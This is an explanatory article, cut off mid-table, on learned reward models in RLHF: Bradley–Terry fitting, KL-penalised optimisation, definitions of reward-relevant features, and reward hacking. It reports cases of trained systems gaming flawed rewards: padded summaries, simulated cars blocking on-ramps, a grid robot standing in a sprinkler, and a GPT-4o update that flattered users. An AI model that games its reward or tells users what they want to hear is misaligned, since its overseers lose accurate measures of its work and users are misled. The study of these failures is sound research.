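# Separating reward-relevant from reward-irrelevant information in learned reward models

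## What are a learned reward, a true reward and a reference policy?

A reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs so that further training can raise those scores. Developers train the reward model on human judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Its scores estimate what people want, but they can also depend on features people do not care about, and a system trained on those scores will then produce more of those features.

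Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of a long Reddit post. The first tells the story in two sentences. The second adds a sentence that needlessly repeats them in other words. The model may still score the second summary higher, because it was trained on judgements in which the longer summary usually won, often for the good reason that it covered more of the story.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, measured this tendency at OpenAI. Their instructions asked raters to value short, to-the-point summaries, but listed this fifth of six criteria, in roughly descending order of importance. Raters made small edits that improved existing summaries, and the team checked how often other people and the reward model preferred the edited version. Across all edits, people preferred it 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. When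 the edit shortened the summary, the rates fell to 76.4% for people and 62.6% for the reward model. Perhaps people also liked length a little, but the reward model's rate fell much further.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

This experiment uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers first train that model on examples of the kind of answer they want, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is a policy, the rule by which the system writes its answers, where π(y | x) is the probability that it writes answer y when the prompt is x. Developers keep a frozen copy of this initial policy, called the reference policy, π_ref.

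Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) chose comparisons for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* because people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores. Stiennon's team later released 64,832 comparisons of summaries from several versions of the policy, both with each other and with summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts.

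Turning clicks into scores takes an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in its standard form. Each answer has a hidden reward h(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(h(x, y₁)) / ( exp(h(x, y₁)) + exp(h(x, y₂)) )

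where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two hidden rewards matters. If they are equal, the rater picks either answer half the time. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88%.

The reward model, r(x, y), is usually the SFT model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

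Here y_w is the answer that won the comparison, y_l is the one that lost, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. When z is the score of y_w minus the score of y_l, σ(z) is the Bradley–Terry probability that y_w wins. The loss falls as the network scores winners further above losers.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero. As a convention, Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is also not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another, because no rater compared the two.

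### Optimising the policy

With r fixed, training changes the policy π, which begins as a copy of π_ref, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) )

E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from the current policy π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under π_ref. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from π_ref, and the second term is called the KL penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the current practice, in which the training program spreads this penalty over the answer's tokens (word-pieces) and adds the reward model's score at the end.

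Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve variety in the answers and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had data. In their story-continuation tasks, the reference policy also helped define what counted as good, because raters judged only style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution:

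π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts from the objective for one prompt, which is the average over π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and merging the logarithms turns this into −β · KL(π ‖ π_best) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two policies are identical, so π = π_best maximizes the objective.

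Suppose, for example, that the reference policy pads 20% of its summaries and the reward model gives padded summaries one extra point. With β = 0.5, the odds of padding rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and the optimal policy pads 65% of its summaries. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy pads almost every summary. The reward model's error is the same in both cases, but a smaller β increases its effect on the policy.

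Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a factor has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies. This is a limitation of accuracy, the usual measure of reward models, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* as the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the reward gaps between answers, but the optimal policy depends on them exponentially.

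Real training only approaches the optimum. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which is too many to compute, so developers use algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) that change the network in small steps. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log( π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Z term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The scaled log-ratio of the two policies then serves as the learned reward.

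Best-of-N draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without training the policy. This also moves the output away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 nats for N = 64.

### Good, preferred and scored

The formulas so far contain two rewards, h for what raters prefer and r for what the reward model scores. Neither is the true reward, R(x, y), which is how good the answer actually is. Many papers treat R and h as the same thing. Razin and colleagues, for instance, posit an unknown "ground truth" reward that encodes at least some aspects of human preferences. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the gap between r and h has a different remedy from the gap between h and R. More comparisons from the same raters can bring r closer to h, but they don't change the difference between h and R.

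Such differences are easy to find. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the trained policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, and the team suspected that some raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the raters 46% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Stiennon's team responded by training its raters closely and answering their questions in a shared chat room, which apparently narrowed the gap. Its raters and researchers agreed on 77% of two-way choices, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves.

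A deployed product shows the same gap at a larger scale. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert recounts how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 using a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users did prefer the update in A/B tests, which show different users different versions, but it was a bad model that endorsed nearly anything they told it. Expert testers thought it felt off, and OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

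A good average can hide the gap between h and r. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). But on edits that shortened a summary, the same model fell 14 points behind people.

Padding also shows why the three are hard to separate in practice. When the team controlled for length, raters' preference for the trained policies over the Reddit users' summaries dropped by about 5 points, to around 65%. So h already included some preference for length. Whether R should include it too depends on how much of the extra text added content.

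A standard measure of such connections is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it is zero exactly when they are independent. The mutual information between a summary's length and its learned reward can be high even when length itself isn't rewarded, because longer summaries tend to cover more.

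### What stands in for the true reward

Nobody can observe R directly, so experiments with language models often use a second, larger reward model in its place. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as their "gold" standard, because human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised policies against these smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold model is both the rater and the truth in this design, so R and h are identical and only the gap between h and r can be studied.

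Gold models match human preferences imperfectly. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) matched 75.2% of human preferences in its validation data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a gold model of 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, using votes on the site as labels instead of raters' judgments. It reached 79% agreement on held-out pairs, but they warn that this figure is for stories written by people and does not establish that the model reliably judges a trained policy's later output. Some of the shortfall must be noise, given how often people disagree with each other.

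A bias shared by the gold model and the small reward model does not average out the way noise does. If both give higher scores to padded summaries for the same reasons, the gold model will score padding as an improvement.

 

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also used a larger reward model as the true reward for a chatbot. They left out the run that would have trained directly on it because they found that a policy could exploit its errors too. Lambert describes a variant in which Anthropic split the human comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised a policy against the first and scored it with the second. This exposes errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors the raters made throughout, because those appear in both halves.

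A learned substitute for human judgment can differ from it even on a simple task. Ziegler and colleagues trained two policies to write text with positive sentiment, one using a classifier of Amazon reviews in place of human raters and the other using 5,000 human comparisons. Human raters preferred the second policy's text 77% of the time.

In simulators, experimenters can write the true reward as code. Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the flawed reward is their average speed. Tasks like this run over many steps, and each action changes the situations that follow. A policy's occupancy measure captures this. It is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less.

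μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

The sum runs over time steps t, where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in parentheses holds and 0 otherwise, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values of μ add up to 1. A policy's expected reward is the average reward over all states and actions, weighted by μ. For a chatbot that answers once, the state is the prompt and the action is the answer, so μ is the probability of the prompt times π(y | x). Lamparth and colleagues call μ the policy-induced distribution and distinguish it from the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and answers on which someone tests a reward model.

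A programmed score matches the true reward exactly only because the experimenter defines it as the true reward. In the traffic task, the experimenter also writes the flawed reward by hand, so no network learns from raters. Such experiments are good evidence about what optimisation does to a flawed reward, but not about which flaws a learned reward will have.

Expert labels come closest to R. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing the best possible summaries by the researchers' own judgement. Those researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, rising to 95% on cases they had discussed, so a single expert's label is noisy and discussion helps a lot. One of their training runs went through a million summaries, far more than a panel of experts could read, so expert labels are only practical for spot checks on a finished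 policy. Stiennon and colleagues also cautioned that where people disagree about what a system should do, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and the people the system affects should help define good behaviour.

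## When does a piece of information count as relevant to reward?

Even someone who knew the true reward exactly would have to decide which features of an answer are relevant to it. For example, longer summaries can earn more true reward on average even if adding words to a summary never improves it. Whether length is then relevant depends on the definition of relevance, and researchers use at least four.

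To illustrate the problem, suppose there are 100 summaries of one Reddit post, and the true reward R is 1 if a summary mentions the main event and 0 otherwise.

| | Mentions the event (R = 1) | Omits the event (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 10 |
| Short | 10 | 40 |

### Statistical dependence

The simplest definition is that information is irrelevant if its mutual information with reward is zero, so that knowing it doesn't help anyone guess the reward. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, built a method on this idea for policies that act on camera images, such as one that controls a simulated robot in front of a moving background. They split the state at time t into a relevant part s⁺ₜ and an irrelevant part s⁻ₜ, and require that

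I(Rₜ ; s⁻ₜ) = 0

where I is mutual information and Rₜ is the reward at time t. They also require that s⁺ₜ alone determines the reward.

By this test, length is relevant in the table. If we know nothing about a summary, its two possible rewards are equally likely, so the uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the length changes the odds to 80:20 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. But padding a short summary that omits the event leaves its reward at 0.

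Mutual information can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a simulated arm has to reach a ball in a random place, and the reward depends on the distance between them. The arm's position alone carries little information about that distance. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) tested the 2021 method on such a task in *Denoised MDPs* and found that it let information about the arm into the irrelevant part. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards.) The requirement that s⁺ₜ alone determines the reward forbids this in theory, but training enforces that requirement only approximately.

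### Controllability

Wang and colleagues sort information by whether the policy's actions influence it and whether it affects reward. In their example, a person wakes up and wants to let as much sunlight as possible into the room. The curtain is controllable and relevant to reward. The weather also affects the light, but the person can't control it. Opening the curtain scares away a bird, so the bird is controllable but irrelevant. A plane crossing the sky far away is neither controllable nor relevant. They argue that the best action depends only on the curtain.

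Ignoring the weather takes some justification, because it does affect the reward. Let x be the information that actions influence, and let y be a process that runs by itself and never influences x. If the reward is a term for x plus a term for y, the expected total is

E[ Σ γᵗ Rˣ(xₜ) ] + E[ Σ γᵗ Rʸ(yₜ) ]

where Rˣ and Rʸ are the two terms. The second expectation is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. Both conditions matter here. Sailors can't control the wind, but it moves the boat, so it influences x. A traffic light changes by itself and doesn't move the car, but the penalty for driving on depends on the light and the car together, so the reward isn't a sum.

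The sunlight example does not quite fit this argument either, because the light that enters the room is roughly the product of the light outside and how far the curtain is open. The weather does not affect the best choice here simply because an open curtain is at least as good as a closed one in any weather. If opening the curtain also let heat escape, the best choice would depend on the weather.

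For a chatbot that answers once, the prompt is the only thing the policy does not control. A reward term that depends only on the prompt is therefore irrelevant, because it adds the same amount to every answer to that prompt. The policy controls everything in the answer, including padding, so controllability does not help separate padding from content.

### Holding the other features fixed

Lamparth and colleagues compare answers that agree in everything else. They list measurable features of an answer, φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A feature φᵢ is spurious if the average true reward

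E[ R(x, y) | x, φ₁(x, y), …, φ_K(x, y) ]

does not change with φᵢ while the prompt x and the other features stay the same. The average is over the audit distribution.

Suppose the list for the 100 summaries has two features, length and whether the summary mentions the event. At either length, summaries that mention the event have a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. Length is therefore spurious by this definition, although its mutual information with reward is 0.28 bits.

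The result depends on which features are on the list. If length is the only one, there is nothing else to hold fixed, so the average reward is 0.8 for long summaries and 0.2 for short ones, and length becomes relevant.

Whether a feature counts as relevant also depends on the data. Suppose that every long summary mentioned the event and every short one omitted it. Once someone knew either the length or whether the event was mentioned, the other feature would tell them nothing more about the reward, so both would count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues exclude exact duplicates of this kind by assumption. They also assume that for almost every answer there is another possible answer that differs from it in only one feature.

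They acknowledge that ordinary text doesn't fully meet this second assumption. A three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks, so their number can't vary freely while the length stays fixed. The same is true of other counts, such as the number of bullet points or headers. Features that describe the answer as a whole, such as how confident it sounds, come closer to meeting the assumption.

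The length of real answers is also harder to classify than length in the table. Some of it makes an answer more comprehensive and some of it is hedging or flattery, but the definition requires length as a whole to be either relevant or irrelevant. Such mixed features generally count as relevant, so an increase in useless length would not count as an increase in spurious information.

### Changing one feature alone

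The causal definition uses an experiment instead of observation. A feature of an answer is irrelevant if changing it, with everything else held fixed, never changes the true reward R. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to their direct effects, this means no arrow runs from the feature to R. Lamparth and colleagues treat this as the basic notion, and their conditional definition as the version of it that can be detected through observation.

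The two definitions agree under three conditions. The data must contain enough independent variation in each feature. No unlisted factor can influence both the features and the reward. The data must also be "faithful" to the causal diagram, meaning variables are independent only where the diagram implies it.

The condition on unlisted factors is easy to violate. Careful writers might both write longer summaries and get people's names right. If correct names add to the true reward but are missing from the list of features, longer summaries will have higher reward even among those that mention the event. Length is then relevant by the conditional definition, although adding words to a summary would not raise its reward.

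Two research teams have disagreed about whether the greenness of a television picture is relevant to reward in RoboDesk, a simulated robot task. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a robot arm presses a button that turns the television green, and the reward depends directly on how green the picture is. They classify the greenness as controllable and relevant to reward. In 2023, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested their own method, IFactor, on the task in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, and it classified the greenness as controllable but irrelevant. They argue that the greenness doesn't help predict the reward if you already know the arm is pressing the button.

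The greenness is relevant by the causal definition, because turning the television green with a remote control would raise the reward without a button press. Liu and colleagues define a variable as relevant if a path of causal arrows leads from it to the reward. Since the reward depends directly on the greenness, their definition seems to make it relevant too. However, their method looks for such paths through statistical dependence. It probably missed this one because the press almost determined the colour, and faithfulness fails when one variable determines another. A policy that ignored the screen would do well until the button stopped working.

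The causal definition is the most useful one for reward models because training a policy changes the answers. If a policy learned to pad all 50 short summaries in the table, all 100 would be long. The average true reward would still be 0.5, even though length and reward were correlated in the original summaries.

### Reward now and reward later

In tasks with many steps, information can matter without affecting the current reward. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that earns reward for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the best action might require knowing the pose of the whole body, since a bent knee, for example, can affect whether the next step succeeds.

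They describe relevant features informally as those needed to predict the best actions, which is broader than their formal condition on the current reward. Another of their assumptions closes part of this gap. The two parts of the state must evolve separately:

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = p(s⁺ₜ₊₁ | s⁺ₜ, aₜ) · p(s⁻ₜ₊₁ | s⁻ₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the action. The pose affects where the centre of mass goes next, so it has to be in the relevant part as well. Fu and colleagues concede that the assumption may be too strong. It fails, for example, if a stray block can collide with the block that the robot is supposed to move.

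Liu and colleagues define a variable as relevant if a path of causal arrows leads from it to the present reward or any later one. Assuming faithfulness, they prove that a variable is relevant exactly when it and the return, Gₜ, are statistically dependent given the previous action, the current action and the previous values of the relevant variables. The return is the sum of present and future rewards, with later ones counting for less.

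Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy needs all of these variables, controllable or not, and present this as a challenge to Wang and colleagues. Their example is driving, where a policy must respond to the weather and to other cars. But much of the dispute comes from the two teams using "controllable" differently. For Liu and colleagues, a variable is controllable only if the last action affects it directly. In one of their tasks, which is to balance a pole on a moving cart, a push moves the cart at once and the pole one step later, so the pole's angle counts as uncontrollable. Wang and colleagues let a policy ignore a variable only if it runs independently of the policy's actions and never influences the controllable part. The pole, the other cars (which react to the driver) and a wet road don't meet both conditions, so both teams would keep them.

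The teams differ on whether to include a process that runs by itself and only adds to the reward. Liu and colleagues include it because it has a causal path to reward, and they call the resulting set of variables minimal for learning a policy. That seems too strong, because the set contains what is needed to predict the return, which can be more than is needed to choose an action.

The distinction between information relevant to immediate reward and information relevant to later reward applies only when the policy has to act over many steps. A chatbot that answers once and then gets its score has no later reward.

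### Training a model to make the split

A policy that acts on camera images has no labels for which pixels matter. One approach is to train a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers (its state) and predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and the action. Many world models learn by reconstructing the image from the state, which pushes them to store everything visible. Fu and colleagues showed how this can hurt performance by testing Dreamer, a well-known world model, in a task where a simulated cheetah must run. With a plain background, models of half and twice the usual size did about equally well. With a complex background, all of them did much worse, and larger models did better than smaller ones, apparently because the background used up most of their capacity.

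Their remedy was to train two encoders, one for the relevant part of the state and one for the irrelevant part. The relevant part has to predict the reward. A separate network tries to predict the reward from the irrelevant part, and the encoder for that part learns to make the prediction fail. The two parts reconstruct the image together. An empty irrelevant part would meet all these requirements, so the irrelevant part also has to reconstruct the image on its own. After training, predictions of reward from the irrelevant part were about as bad as always guessing the average. But the balance between these objectives is easily upset. Rewards are rare and noisy early in training, which weakens the training signal that keeps reward information out of the irrelevant part, so that part can end up encoding information the policy needs.

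Wang and colleagues instead use a loss that penalizes information in x at least as much as information elsewhere, so training tends to move whatever it can out of x. For their main experiments they used a version with only x and y, which discards uncontrollable information but keeps things like the bird. The good results of this version are therefore mostly evidence for splitting information by controllability.

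*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) makes that split without reward data. It trains one part of the state to carry information about which action the policy took and the other part to carry none, then plans with the first part alone. On a reaching task with two coloured rectangles added to the images, its model succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 10% and 7% for two similar models without the split. On clean images it succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 66% and 86% for the other two. Nothing in this training would lead a model to discard the bird, and the model would probably discard the traffic light.

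None of these methods guarantees a correct split, because many different splits can fit the same data. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can recover each of the four groups up to a one-to-one transformation. Each recovered group then contains all the information in the true group and nothing from the other three, although the individual variables inside it may be scrambled. The proof uses actions and returns as separate clues:

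- Actions directly change only the controllable variables, so comparing different actions reveals the controllable variables as a block.
- Only the relevant variables affect the return, which reveals the relevant variables as a block.
- The overlap of these blocks is the group that is both controllable and relevant, and the other three groups follow by similar reasoning.

The assumptions are demanding. The image and the return together must determine all the hidden variables, including whatever else affects the return, through a smooth and invertible function. That function must also vary enough from state to state, which rules out a linear one. The hidden variables may influence each other only across time steps.

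IFactor approximates the split in practice with a training objective that increases the mutual information between the relevant part and the return and reduces it for the irrelevant part, with matching terms for actions. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the true and recovered groups each explained more than 90% of the variance in the other. The greenness in RoboDesk shows that the separation can be less clean on a task that wasn't designed to fit the theorem.

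### What CausalDreamer measured

Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, added the four groups to a pretrained world model with 350 million parameters. They froze the component that compresses each video frame into a code, and trained four small networks to re-encode that code into four groups of equal size. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and only the two relevant groups feed a reward predictor. The training loss is

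loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 · reward prediction error

where the reconstruction uses all four groups together. They then fine-tuned the rest of the world model to predict the new code from one frame to the next.

Jha and colleagues tested the split in a way that closely follows the causal definition. They rendered two tasks twice, with the same motion and rewards but different backgrounds, and measured where the code changed. The irrelevant groups accounted for 79% of the change in one task and 74% in the other, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding halves of the original code. Training clearly moved background information toward the irrelevant groups, but 21% and 26% of the change still occurred in the relevant groups, even though the backgrounds had no effect on reward. Reward information could also end up in the irrelevant groups, because the loss does not penalize this,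 and Jha and colleagues did not test for it.

The evidence that the split improves planning is weaker. Each model received a score on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1.

| Tasks | Original model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks seen in training | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of those tasks | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | −0.055 |

A control model with the same amount of extra training but no groups scored 0.167 on the familiar tasks, using half as many episodes, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But most of the gain comes from one task, turning an object with a robotic finger, where the score rose from 0.067 to 0.237. On the other nine tasks, the original model averaged 0.187 and CausalDreamer averaged 0.195.

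On the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better in all three cases where the background or the object changed and worse in all three where the maze layout changed. This is roughly what one would hope for from a model that ignores irrelevant changes, since a new background doesn't affect the reward but a new maze changes the best route. However, the pattern could be partly due to chance, because each task had only 20 episodes and there were no significance tests. The component that predicts rewards during planning also uses all four groups, so planning does not fully maintain the split.

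The methods here that use rewards take them from a simulator and sort information by whatever reward they receive. If the reward came from a reward model that scores padded responses higher, these methods would put padding in the relevant groups. That would be correct for the learned reward but wrong for the true one, and a better encoder would only separate the groups more cleanly without correcting the error.

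## What can a reference policy and the true reward together reveal?

Researchers cannot find the errors in a learned reward from the learned reward alone. With the true reward and a reference policy, they can score the policy's answers and see which features correlate with high true reward. They can also check how the mix of features changes when they train a policy on the learned reward.

### Scoring the reference policy's answers

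Suppose the true reward R is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one. A researcher draws 100 answers from the reference policy and sorts them by accuracy and length.

| | Accurate (R = 1) | Inaccurate (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 | 20 |
| Short | 20 | 30 |

Length predicts the true reward here, since 60% of the long answers are accurate, compared with 40% of the short ones. The correlation between length and true reward is 0.2. But length doesn't predict the true reward once accuracy is fixed, so it is a spurious predictor.

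Now suppose that a learned reward gives 1 for accuracy and adds 0.5 if the answer is long. A third of its top score comes from length, which does not matter. It still looks like a good reward model, because its correlation with the true reward on these answers is 0.91.

### What makes a proxy reasonable?

Laidlaw and colleagues use this kind of correlation to define a reasonable proxy. A proxy is a flawed reward, learned or written by hand, that stands in for the true one. They wanted a less strict definition than the one Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Under that definition, two rewards form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other.

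Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, and another always cleans only the attic. Switching to the attic-only policy raises the proxy from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may act at random, any pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes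 each action in each state. Random policies can adjust these frequencies by small amounts, so if two rewards weight them differently, some adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other.

By this standard almost every learned reward is hackable, so the standard cannot separate good reward models from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest studying when a hackable proxy is still safe under limited optimisation.

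Laidlaw and colleagues instead ask how the proxy behaves where the reference policy goes. Let J(π, R) be the reward R that policy π earns on average. A reward r is a correlated proxy if

ρ = E[ (r − J(π_ref, r))/σ_r · (R − J(π_ref, R))/σ_R ] > 0

where the average E is over states and actions from the reference policy, and σ_r and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two rewards there. This excludes a reward such as −R, which has a correlation of −1. Optimising −R would certainly lower the true reward, but nobody would call it a proxy that went wrong.

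The definition puts no limit on how much r and R differ in situations the reference policy never reaches. Some earlier work on robust control assumed that the two rewards differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this assumption fails in many realistic cases, because the difference can be arbitrarily large in some states.

They also prove that an accurate learned reward meets their definition. If the average squared difference between r and R on the reference policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of R, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. This result applies most directly to a network trained to predict scores. The scores of a network trained on comparisons have no fixed zero for each prompt. This can distort a correlation computed across prompts, so comparing answers to the same prompt makes more sense. Lamparth and colleagues correct their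 measure of how much a reward depends on a feature for the same reason.

### How the correlation breaks down

Under the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

The reference policy is a natural threshold, because a developer whose optimised policy does worse could have kept the reference policy instead. A proxy is hackable if at least one policy that is optimal for it falls below the threshold. For example, a reward for length alone is a correlated proxy for accuracy in the table above (ρ = 0.2), but it is also hackable, because a policy that writes only long, inaccurate answers is optimal for it.

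Laidlaw and colleagues' clearest case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share a highway with human drivers. The reference policy drives the autonomous cars according to a common model of human driving. Under that policy, higher average speed goes along with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy. But when they optimised for speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill.

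Blocking the ramp can raise average speed. Suppose ten cars on the highway can drive at 100 km/h if two cars on the ramp never join, but all twelve slow to 60 km/h if the two do join. Blocking the ramp raises the average across all twelve from 60 to 83 km/h, even though two never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the reference policy's data contained almost no examples of high average speed with endless commutes.

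Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in four more settings:

- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown restrictions in a simulated population, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy puts saving money on insulin first.
- **Chatbot:** the proxy is a small reward model and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
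- **Tomatoes:** a robot in a grid of squares earns true reward for watering tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. After optimisation with no penalty for moving away from that policy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below the threshold. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

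| Setting | Reference policy | Optimised for the proxy | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The scales differ between settings, so values can only be compared within a row. In the traffic task, total commute time grew about 25-fold. In the four settings that included a run trained on the true reward, that run beat the reference policy, so the proxy probably caused the losses, not the training method.

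These results are good evidence that the definition fits cases that people already call reward hacking. We can learn little from them about how common such cases are, because earlier researchers had picked out the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks as examples of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for several environments in 2022, and that optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

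A reward model can correlate highly with the true reward and still produce a bad policy when optimised, because rare behaviour barely affects the correlation. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are accurate, and one in a thousand is nonsense containing a phrase to which the reward model wrongly gives 3 points. The reward model correctly gives accurate answers 1 point and all other answers 0. Its correlation with the true reward is then 0.98. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows that with β = 0.5, about 9% of the optimal policy's answers are nonsense and 80% are accurate. With β = 0.25, 85% are nonsense and only 14% are accurate, compared with 50% under the reference policy.

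### Optimising for the true reward keeps irrelevant features in proportion

The same formula gives a test that looks for the irrelevant feature itself and does not wait for the true reward to fall. Let z stand for all the relevant features of an answer and φ for an irrelevant one. The true reward then depends only on the prompt x and on z, so every answer with the same z has the same reward. Optimising for R under a KL penalty multiplies the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor. Adding up the answers with given values of φ and z gives

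π_best(φ, z | x) = π_ref(φ, z | x) · exp(R(x, z)/β) / Z(x)

and adding up over all values of φ gives

π_best(z | x) = π_ref(z | x) · exp(R(x, z)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing the top line by the bottom one cancels the reward and Z(x), which leaves

π_best(φ | z, x) = π_ref(φ | z, x)

A policy optimised for the true reward may change how often it writes accurate answers, but the share of long answers among the accurate ones stays the same. If that share changes, the policy was optimised for something that favours length. At any given level of accuracy, a bonus b for long answers multiplies the odds of a long answer against a short one by exp(b/β).

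For the 100 answers above and β = 0.5, the point for accuracy multiplies the weight of accurate answers by exp(2), about 7.4. Long accurate answers go from 30 to 222 and short ones from 20 to 148, while the inaccurate answers keep their weights of 20 and 30. If the learned reward adds 0.5 for length, the weight of every long answer also grows by a factor of exp(1), about 2.7. Dividing by the totals gives these policies:

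| | Reference policy | Optimised for accuracy | Optimised for accuracy plus length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
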